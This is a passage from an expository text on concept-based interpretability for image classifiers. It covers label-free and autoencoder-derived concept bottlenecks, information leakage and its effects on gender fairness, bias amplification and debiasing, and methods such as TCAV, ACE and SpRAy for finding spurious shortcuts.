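Few datasets come with expert labels for every concept. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the experts with two existing models. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the list, and the image-text model CLIP took the place of the labels. The method has four steps:

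1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete concepts that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or do not seem to appear in the training images.
3. Use CLIP to measure how well each image matches each concept's name. Then train a linear layer on an existing network's activations, so that each output rises and falls with the match for one concept. Drop any concept that the layer cannot reproduce well.
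4. Train a final linear layer to predict the class, with most of its weights set to zero.

This made it possible to build a bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model used 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. On the bird photographs, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%.

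Experts list the concepts they consider relevant to a class, while GPT-3 lists what people tend to write about it, including its surroundings, because one of the questions is about them. For a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the filters deleted "the ocean" and "a gasoline station" only because the list already included "the sea" and "a gas station". A model that uses "the sea" to recognise ships has learned a shortcut, even though the concept has a clear name and passed every filter.

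The concept lists also vary. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet list a second time, accuracy hardly changed (71.9%), but the new model could give noticeably different concepts and weights for the same photograph. Both explanations can correctly describe their own models, but the choice between them depends partly on chance, so neither list is uniquely right.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the outputs matched their names by showing online workers the ten images that most strongly activated each ImageNet concept. The workers agreed that the name fitted in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for automatically named neurons in a standard network. Because the test used only these images, it would miss many errors on others. One photograph of a strainer received a high value for "a hat", and the model predicted "poke bonnet". Setting "a hat" to zero corrected the prediction.

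Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the concepts in label-free and similar models with expert labels. Labels from image-text models could differ considerably from those from experts, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many models also gave correct answers using poor concepts, so a high task score does not show that the concepts are accurate. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) responds to such findings with a method that adds a small number of human labels. For medical data, Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend methods that use expert labels where these exist.

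### Concepts that a network has already learned

A list written in advance may omit what a network needs, or include concepts that no image can show, such as "warm to the touch" for a skin lesion. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. The researchers, from MIT and Politecnico di Milano, proceed as follows:

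1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. This is a small network that reconstructs the activations from another list of numbers, with a penalty that keeps most of those numbers at zero for any one image. Each number is a candidate concept.
2. Show GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, ten pictures that strongly activate a candidate and ten that do not. Ask it to name what the first ten have in common, without using the name of a class.
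3. Ask GPT-4.1 to mark the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. Train a concept predictor on these labels, using the original network's activations as input, and then a linear layer that computes the answer from the concepts.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders in this way, but only with CLIP. It named each concept with the closest word in a large vocabulary, and the names could be baffling. In a comparison by De Santis and colleagues, such a model explained its prediction for a photograph of a great grey shrike with "colors", "kramer" and "flea", among other words. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from CLIP but uses a multimodal language model to name them.

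The MIT and Milan method limits how many concepts matter to a prediction, partly to keep explanations short and reduce leakage. The limit is an average of five, although MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes it as "only five concepts for each prediction". A concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. De Santis and colleagues count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total, and set the model so that this number averages five across images and classes.

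For one photograph of a bridegroom, the five largest contributions were 4.07, 2.06, 1.62, 1.27 and 0.46, while the other 2,643 concepts added 0.26 in total. The first four make up about 93% of the total and the first five about 97%, so this prediction counts as using five concepts, though others may need more. The bird model as a whole still gave weight to 271 of its 278 concepts.

The table shows accuracy on the test images. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each type of skin lesion, so the most common type does not dominate the result.

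| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues, five concepts on average | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues, average over limits from 5 to 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| Label-free model, five concepts on average | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |

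The label-free model scored much lower than in Oikarinen and colleagues' own tests, where it could use 25 to 35 concepts per class. The new method came closer to the black-box networks' accuracy than the other bottleneck models did. But with about five concepts, it misclassified 27.3% of skin lesions, about a third more than the black box's 20.6%.

Extracted concepts are those that helped the original network make predictions, which can include shortcuts, rather than those an expert says the model should use. The concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed most to the bridegroom prediction. The method doesn't show that this concept is appropriate, but identifying it is useful because a model that recognises a groom by the bride beside him may fail when he is alone or marrying another man.

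The concept names are also uncertain. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels for birds matched human labels only 69% of the time, although the human labels were themselves unreliable. In the skin-lesion model, some minor concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting on the example images, which had drawn attention to the skin around the mole. An auditor concerned about race would need to know whether the model used skin tone or merely had a badly named concept, but could not tell from the explanation alone. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a bottleneck model has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

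The result is also a new model, with its own concept predictor and final layer. The skin-lesion version scored 6.6 percentage points lower than the original network, so the two must disagree on at least 6.6% of the test images. A hospital that replaces the original with the new model gets explanations of the decisions it will use. If it keeps the original and uses the new model only for explanations, Rudin's objection to surrogates applies.

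## Information leakage and what it does to fairness

The concept values in a bottleneck model are usually numbers such as 0.93 rather than yes or no. Suppose the knee model typically gives "bone spurs" a value of 0.95 for men who have them and 0.85 for women who have them. Both values correctly indicate spurs, but the final part of the model, which computes the answer, can also use the difference to tell men from women, even though no concept on the list is called "female". This is called information leakage because the value contains information beyond what the concept's name describes.

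Leakage is what a predicted concept value reveals beyond what the true value does. This distinguishes it from a proxy. If women had bone spurs more often than men, the true presence of spurs would be a proxy for sex, even without leakage. An auditor therefore has to look for leakage among people whose true concepts are the same.

### How concept values come to carry more than their names

Training a concept bottleneck model requires each concept value to contain the information about its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case a value could encode the entire image and still meet this requirement.

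Joint training, which fits the concepts and the answer at the same time, rewards a network for using this freedom. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee arthritis from each of the ten concepts Koh and colleagues had used, one concept at a time. For comparison, they predicted the grade from each concept's true label. The table gives the typical error (root mean square).

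| How the grade was predicted | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With only one concept, the true label gave an error of 0.80 and the jointly trained model an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts. The model's value for that concept must have carried a lot of information about the grade that was unrelated to the concept itself.

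The other two methods in this table train the concept predictor without the answers, but sequential training can still leak information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this using images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were always "no" and could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two predicted values told them apart with 69% accuracy.

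Information leaks because a concept's value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher value for "is a 4". The values for "is a 4" closely followed the main dimension along which the images differed (a correlation of −0.72). That dimension alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time, even though no one had trained the concept predictor to pass on this information.

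Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task needs. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined the answer by three unrelated concepts but gave a jointly trained model only two of them. The true labels for those two would have supported an AUC of 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

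### Many weak signals make a strong one

A single concept may leak very little about a person's sex and still contribute to a serious problem. Suppose a model has 30 concept values and is used on equal numbers of men and women. Within each sex, the values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of each value differs by 0.5 between the sexes. The best way to guess sex from one value is to put the boundary halfway between the two averages, 0.25 from each. The guess is then right with probability Φ(0.25), or about 60%.

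If we add the 30 values, the averages of the totals differ by 30 × 0.5 = 15, but the standard deviation grows only to √30, or about 5.5, because independent variations partly cancel. The gap is therefore d = 0.5 × √30 ≈ 2.74 standard deviations, and the guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), or about 91%.

Deleting three of the 30 concepts would lower the accuracy of identifying sex only to 90%. Real concept values are seldom independent, so combining them reveals less. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2 within each sex, all 30 would identify sex about 70% of the time. But generated concept lists often contain hundreds or thousands of entries.

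### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If c is a true concept, ĉ its predicted value, y the answer and H(y) the total uncertainty about the answer, then the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

A score of 0 means that the predicted value contains no more information about the answer than the true concept does. A second score, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

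Accuracy tests can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures of shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model still had the highest possible accuracy. The second fell 67 percentage points short of that because its final part depended on information missing from the true concepts. Both leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as worse.

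These scores measure information about the task. To study fairness, an auditor could replace the answer y with sex, but averaging over concepts would then be misleading. In the example of 30 values, if the true concepts reveal nothing about sex, each value scores only about 0.04 out of 1, but together the values remove about 70% of the uncertainty about a person's sex.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage across all the concepts at once as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), where c and ĉ now stand for the whole lists. They train one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then estimate leakage by how much better the second classifier does. They tested this mainly on artificial data. The estimates depended on the type of classifier, and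 some were negative, although the real quantity cannot be.

Both approaches need true concept labels, and a low leakage score does not prove that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found a concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model and 0.002 for ECBM, which scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

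### Bias amplification

Leakage lets a model use a person's sex, but its answers don't necessarily reveal more about sex than they should. Researchers measure that excess with bias amplification, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced in this form in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. Bias amplification is how accurately someone could guess gender from the model's answers, minus how accurately they could guess it from the answers of an equally good model whose errors are random.

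Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of a person cooking and 100 of a person doing repairs. Women appear in 60 of the cooking photographs and 40 of the repair photographs. Someone who knows only the true activity can guess the person's gender correctly 60% of the time.

Suppose a model labels 80% of the photographs correctly. If its errors are random, it moves 20 cooking photographs to "repairs", 12 of them showing women, and 20 repair photographs to "cooking", 8 of them showing women. The photographs it labels "cooking" then show 56 women and 44 men, so the guess is right 56% of the time. But if the 20 photographs it moves to "repairs" all show men and the 20 it moves to "cooking" all show women, the photographs labeled "cooking" show 80 women and 20 men. The guess is then right 80% of the time, and the bias amplification is 80 − 56 = 24 percentage points.

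Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to do the guessing. They found amplification of 20.5 points on imSitu, a collection of photographs of people's activities. Amplification was no lower, at 21.6 points, when they selected photographs so that each activity showed equal numbers of men and women. They suggest that models rely on features nobody has labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear more often with women than with men, a model may label too many women as cooking.

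That study probably overstates the amplification, because the guessing network received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and raw scores contain more detail. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) describes other limits of the measure. It does not show whether a model infers the activity from gender or gender from the activity, and the result can depend heavily on the guessing network. It also treats a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 as equal to one from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first model has introduced a bias where there was none.

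### A concept model tested for gender bias

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, published in March 2026 by Tong, Salaun and colleagues at MIT, directly tests whether a concept bottleneck makes a model fairer. It uses 20,792 imSitu photographs of 200 activities, 10,794 showing men or boys and 9,998 showing women or girls. The totals are nearly equal, but on average 61.5% of the people doing a given activity were of the same gender.

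They built a version of the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, with 1,976 concepts left after most of the filters. Its final layer predicted the activity directly from CLIP's scores for the concepts. Most concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle", "beach" and "whiteboard". If only the named concepts mattered, the model should have had little opportunity to use gender.

The concept model amplified bias slightly less than a black-box model that used CLIP's image features directly (8.19% versus 8.68%), but it was also less accurate (41.51% versus 44.10%). CLIP on its own, with no training on these photographs, amplified bias less than either model (7.12%) but had the lowest accuracy (30.74%).

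A short list of concepts may explain little about a prediction. The model correctly labelled one photograph "frying", and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 together had about as much influence as the largest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest, the prediction changed to "cooking", with "frying" in second place. Someone who read only the top of the list would have seen good reasons to predict a kitchen scene, but not why the model chose "frying". The small contributions decided the answer and were hard to interpret, though the example doesn't show that they concerned gender.

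The design makes this likely. The version of CLIP in this study represents a photograph as 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them, up to a change of scale. In principle, 512 sufficiently different sums are enough to recover all 512 numbers, so the scores for 1,976 concepts may retain all the information in them. The scores also mostly fell between about 0.1 and 0.25, even for concepts that were plainly absent, so every photograph had a long list of small values that could contain a hidden pattern.

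### Keeping only the strongest concepts

Tong and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to rely less on weak concept values. They began by forcing more of the final layer's weights to zero, which reduced bias but also accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 12% when each activity could use only about 31 concepts.

A better method kept the k highest concept values for each photograph and set the others to zero. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5%. Each photograph still has only 30 active concepts, but different photographs can use different ones. The version of this model that Tong and colleagues chose for their main comparison had 43.35% accuracy and 7.84% bias amplification, both better than the plain concept model.

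This remedy needs no gender data, so developers can use it where gender wasn't recorded, and it may also reduce bias by race or age. But it cannot stop leakage completely, because the 30 remaining values are still continuous and the choice of concepts also carries information. There are more than 10^66 ways to choose 30 concepts from 1,976.

### Removing gendered concepts: "necktie", "nurse" and "clay"

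The second remedy uses the concept names most directly. To find gendered concepts, Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender instead of activity and looked for the concepts with the largest weights. Alternatively, they asked a language model to rate how strongly each concept was associated with gender, and removed the 46 with the highest ratings.

Removing gendered concepts and retraining did not reduce bias. Tong and colleagues suspect that the retrained model used gender information in the remaining concepts. This fits the example of the 30 weak signals, where removing a few hardly matters because many others carry similar information. Setting the concepts to zero in the finished model, without retraining, worked slightly better because the model could not adapt. Removing the top 50 concepts from the gender predictor lowered bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points, and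 removing the 46 chosen by the language model lowered it by 0.3, while accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

It is also hard to decide which concepts to remove. Three of those most strongly associated with gender illustrate different problems:

- "Necktie" is a proxy. The concept describes clothing that men wear more often, and it has little to do with most activities. Tong and colleagues think it should go.
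- "Nurse" is relevant to some activities, so removing it may cost accuracy. Its value may be biased as well, since Yasser and colleagues found that CLIP mislabels female doctors as nurses much more often than male ones. A high value for "nurse" may therefore partly mean "woman in medical clothing".
- "Clay" was among the ten concepts most predictive of men, and nothing in the word suggests why. Perhaps more men than women in these photographs were handling clay. Or perhaps CLIP's score for "clay" varies with gender even when there is no clay in the picture.

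Labelling a sample of photographs by hand could show which explanation is right for "clay". If the scores differ between men and women in photographs without clay, the concept is leaking information about gender. If they differ only because clay appears more often with men, "clay" is a proxy for gender, though it may be a legitimate one to use in predicting an activity such as sculpting. The name alone makes "necktie" suspicious, but it doesn't settle the other two cases.

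### Adversarial debiasing

The third remedy trains the model against an opponent. A second network, the critic, tries to guess gender from the model's output. The model tries to label activities correctly while making the critic fail, so it minimises

(error on activities) − λ × (error of the critic),

where λ sets how much the second aim matters. The critic keeps learning as the model changes. Wang and colleagues had already used this method on ordinary networks. Applied to a late layer of their imSitu model, it reduced bias amplification from 20.5 to 6.6 points, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 40.1% to 37.9%.

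Tong and colleagues applied it to the final layer of each of their models:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Black box, debiased | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept model, debiased | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept model, top k | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept model, top k, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report that their best model reduces bias amplification by 28% relative to the black box before debiasing. That figure combines the effects of the concepts, the top-k filter and the critic. Compared with the debiased black box, which is a fairer baseline, the concept model is 0.14 percentage points less accurate and has 0.92 points less amplification, a reduction of about 13%. The table gives no margins of error, which matters for differences this small.

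Debiasing helped all three models by similar amounts, so its benefit does not depend on concepts. However, concepts offer a chance to see what changed. For "frying", the concepts that gained the most influence were clearly related to frying, while concepts that could equally support "cooking", such as "a kitchen timer", lost influence. But some large changes were in concepts unrelated to frying, and you cannot tell from their names what the critic removed.

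The method also needs gender labels for the training images and addresses only the attribute the critic is trained to predict. A critic's failure does not prove that the information is gone, because a better critic might succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the information their guessing network finds as a lower limit.

### Designs that limit leakage

Other researchers have tried to prevent leakage at the concept layer. The simplest way is to convert each concept value to yes or no before computing the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Continuous values still gave high accuracy, which could come only from leakage. Yes-or-no values lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level expected without leakage. To preserve some uncertainty, the method makes several slightly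 different yes-or-no predictions and averages the results.

Yes-or-no values can still carry hidden information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. In the example of 30 values, someone could still guess sex correctly about 86% of the time after rounding each value at the midpoint between the two sexes' averages.

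Parisini and colleagues count such models as free of leakage if developers also train the final part independently, on the true concepts. That part never receives predicted values during training, so it cannot learn to exploit hidden patterns in them. This protection is important, but the concept predictor's mistakes can still depend on gender. If it wrongly predicts "nurse" more often for women, the final part will give women different answers even though it has learned nothing about gender.

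Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise the extra information directly. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model gives each yes-or-no concept a fixed target value of +3 when it is present and −3 when it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the model's value and the target. If a man and a woman both have bone spurs, the target is +3 for both, so the model is penalised if it gives them different values. How much leakage remains depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the reward for correct answers.

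Concept embedding models, a popular design, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for other information to leak in. Parisini and colleagues cite experiments on bird photographs in which such models stayed about as accurate after losing up to 90% of their concepts, so their accuracy could hardly have depended on the full set. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs and credit four with preventing leakage, but none with avoiding all six weaknesses in their survey.

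### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%.

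He calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting it. To encourage this, he trains the model to give the right answer after someone replaces all its predicted concepts with true ones. The resulting model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the independently trained model, about as many as two independently trained models shared (4.5).

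This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin a model's accuracy or its response to corrections, but it does not show that the model is fair. The 500 unnamed values could carry a person's sex, and similar weights on the main concepts do not rule this out, as the "frying" photograph showed for small contributions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts and fairness are legitimate, but sets them aside because they apply to deep networks in general. They do, but a developer who chooses a concept model for its fairness is relying on it to differ from other networks in this respect.

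Because concept lists can be incomplete, Parisini and colleagues instead recommend first testing how well the true concepts predict the answer. If even a flexible model cannot predict it accurately from those concepts, and no further concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based approach.

### Which version of the claim survives

A model without a bypass is built so that only the numbers in its concept layer can affect the answer. But those numbers may also encode a person's sex, which can then affect the answer even if it is not a named concept. In the label-free models that Tong and colleagues tested, a gender-neutral list of concepts was therefore poor evidence that the model was gender-neutral.

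The stronger claim can still be true of a particular model and a particular attribute. For sex, it holds if men and women with the same true concepts get concept values with the same distribution:

P(ĉ | c, man) = P(ĉ | c, woman).

Because the answer depends only on ĉ, it must then also have the same distribution for men and women with the same true concepts. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from the concepts themselves, such as "necktie", and an auditor can find these on the list and judge whether they belong.

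An auditor can test this condition by checking whether the predicted concept values help to guess a person's sex once the true concepts are known. The test requires data on people labelled by sex and by every concept, which is feasible for ten signs of arthritis but hardly for 1,976 generated concepts. A model has the best chance of passing if it uses a short list of concepts, gives each a yes-or-no value, and has a final part trained on true concept labels. However, it will be less accurate if the list leaves out something the task needs.

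## Finding features that nobody thought to test

TCAV, ICON and CaCE all start from a concept that an investigator has already named, but concept explanations often get credit for more than testing named concepts. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) write that such explanations make it possible to detect spurious correlations and biases. In making this claim, they do not distinguish a bias that someone suspects from one that nobody has thought of.

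An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag may not need a concept explanation, because they can paste the tag onto X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. Concept vectors are more useful for suspected features that are hard to add or remove, such as a patient's sex. If the auditor has not thought of the tag, they need a method that can identify it as a feature to test.

The safety argument depends mainly on the ability to find features that nobody thought to test, because it concerns failures that nobody can list in advance. The fairness argument depends on this ability less, because auditors already know to check for sex, race and age, although they may not know which other features act as proxies for these.

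### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut the user doesn't know about. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In some versions of the training data, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

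To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the model had assigned to other classes. They added the signal and measured how often the prediction changed to the marked class. If f(x) is the predicted class for image x, s(x) is the same image with the signal added, and j is the marked class, then

spurious score = P(f(s(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They then compared the two kinds of model using three measures:

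- The known-signal measure checks whether the explanation of a spurious model points to the signal when the image contains it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares explanations of spurious and normal models on images without the signal. If they look alike, a user who doesn't know about the signal gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares explanations of the two models on images with the signal. If they look alike, the method may wrongly suggest that a normal model relies on it.

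For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the planted signal itself, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur, even though the blur controlled some models' predictions just as the tag controlled others'.

Scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so they did not reveal any of the spurious signals. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no difference, but this one makes sense because the score for "wrist" measures how a model responds to wrists, and a model can respond to them normally while also relying on a tag.

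Saliency maps often highlighted the tag even in models that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between these maps and a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the method and task.

### Whether people notice the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw saliency maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

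| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2, against 4 from people with no explanation. This is better evidence for TCAV than the captioned-picture experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants never saw TCAV scores. But it supports using TCAV to confirm a suspicion. People who saw TCAV scores without being told about possible signals gave the model a 3, which is lower than 4 but still an undecided answer.

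The hint may also have made people stricter in general. TCAV users rated the spurious model one point below the normal one with or without the hint, and those who received the hint rated both models one point lower than those who didn't. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether the hint helped people understand the fault better or made them more cautious.

### Why two studies disagree about false alarms

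Adebayo and colleagues concluded that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps. But in the 2026 ICON study, Rane and colleagues found that concept vectors could assign up to 11% of the total importance to a timestamp that was absent from the training data.

The example images probably explain much of the difference. Let t be the change in activations that a tag causes, and m the change caused by the visible signs of melanoma. If melanoma makes up a share p of the tagged examples and q of the untagged ones, the difference between their average activations is

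t + (p − q)m.

When the tag is equally common with and without melanoma, p = q and the second term disappears. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the vector contains 0.8m. A melanoma model that ignores the tag will still produce a positive derivative along this vector, because its score rises along m.

Rane and colleagues deliberately made the unused artifact coincide with melanoma or with another artifact that the model did use. Adebayo and colleagues could add their signals to any image, so the tag did not have to coincide with a class in the concept examples. An auditor who collects ordinary photographs has less control over which features appear together and should expect more false alarms.

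The studies also counted false alarms differently. Rane and colleagues treated any importance given to the timestamp as an error, while Adebayo and colleagues used significance tests, which can miss small effects. The earlier result is also hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, similar explanations from normal and spurious models indicate a risk of false alarms. Its test found no significant difference between the explanations, yet the paper treats this as evidence that TCAV is less prone to false alarms.

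### Concepts from parts of images

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) does not need a list of concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed it to extract them from images of a class:

1. Divide about 50 images of the class into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size the network expects and record its activations.
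3. Group segments with similar activations, and discard those that fit no group well.
4. Treat each group as a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

A person then looks at the highest-scoring groups and names them. Applied to Inception V3, ACE found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected for that class. They also made collages by placing pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes studied. Pieces of jersey seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". The collages make the finding more convincing than a TCAV score alone would, because they tested the network on new inputs.

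ACE can find only features that occupy a distinct part of an image. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of their examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE would have the same difficulty with the strength of a scanner's magnet.

Rare features are also easy to miss. If a shortcut appears in 1% of a class's images, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of including it. Even then, ACE may discard it, because a feature that appears only once or twice seldom forms a group. Discarding rare features is sensible when explaining a typical prediction, but it is a serious weakness when searching for rare failures.

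Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that enlarging segments distorts their shape and scale, and that ACE doesn't measure how much information it discards. Their method finds segments with a more capable model and hides the rest of the image without filling it with an artificial colour. It also splits the network's class score between the discovered concepts and a remainder. In one example, the concepts account for 0.66 of the total. As with the unexplained share in ICON, an auditor can tell from the remainder that something is missing, but not what it is.

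### Clustering explanations

Another approach groups the explanations instead of the image parts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one version, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The method first makes a relevance map for each image by dividing the model's score among the pixels. It then clusters the maps, and a person inspects each cluster to work out what the model is doing.

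The best-known result comes from a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, which had gone unnoticed. SpRAy found that an older type of classifier recognised horses in four ways: from the horse and rider, from hurdles and similar surroundings, from the source tag in upright pictures, and from the source tag in wide pictures. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

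But Lapuschkin and colleagues had first noticed the tag while looking at individual maps, so this result mainly shows that SpRAy can find such a feature again. A better example of discovery comes from a deep network trained on the same collection. The researchers had looked through its maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with "aeroplane". SpRAy then revealed a cluster in which the network relied on the borders that software had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output.

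SpRAy produced two clusters for a single source tag, which shows that it groups relevance maps partly by position. This helps it find tags and borders, which tend to appear in the same place. A necktie or a skin marking can appear anywhere, so the maps that highlight it may not form a clear cluster. Like saliency maps, relevance maps show where in an image a model responds, but not which property it responds to.

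### Sparse autoencoders

De Santis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a network's activations. A common design turns a layer's activations, a, into a longer list of features, z, and then into a reconstruction, â:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(a − b₁) + b₂)), â = W₂z + b₃.

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimize the squared difference between a and â. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations and the autoencoder has 10,000 features with K = 30. Each input then has at most 30 active features, but different inputs can use different ones. This limit makes a feature more likely to stand for one property, such as "Arabic text".

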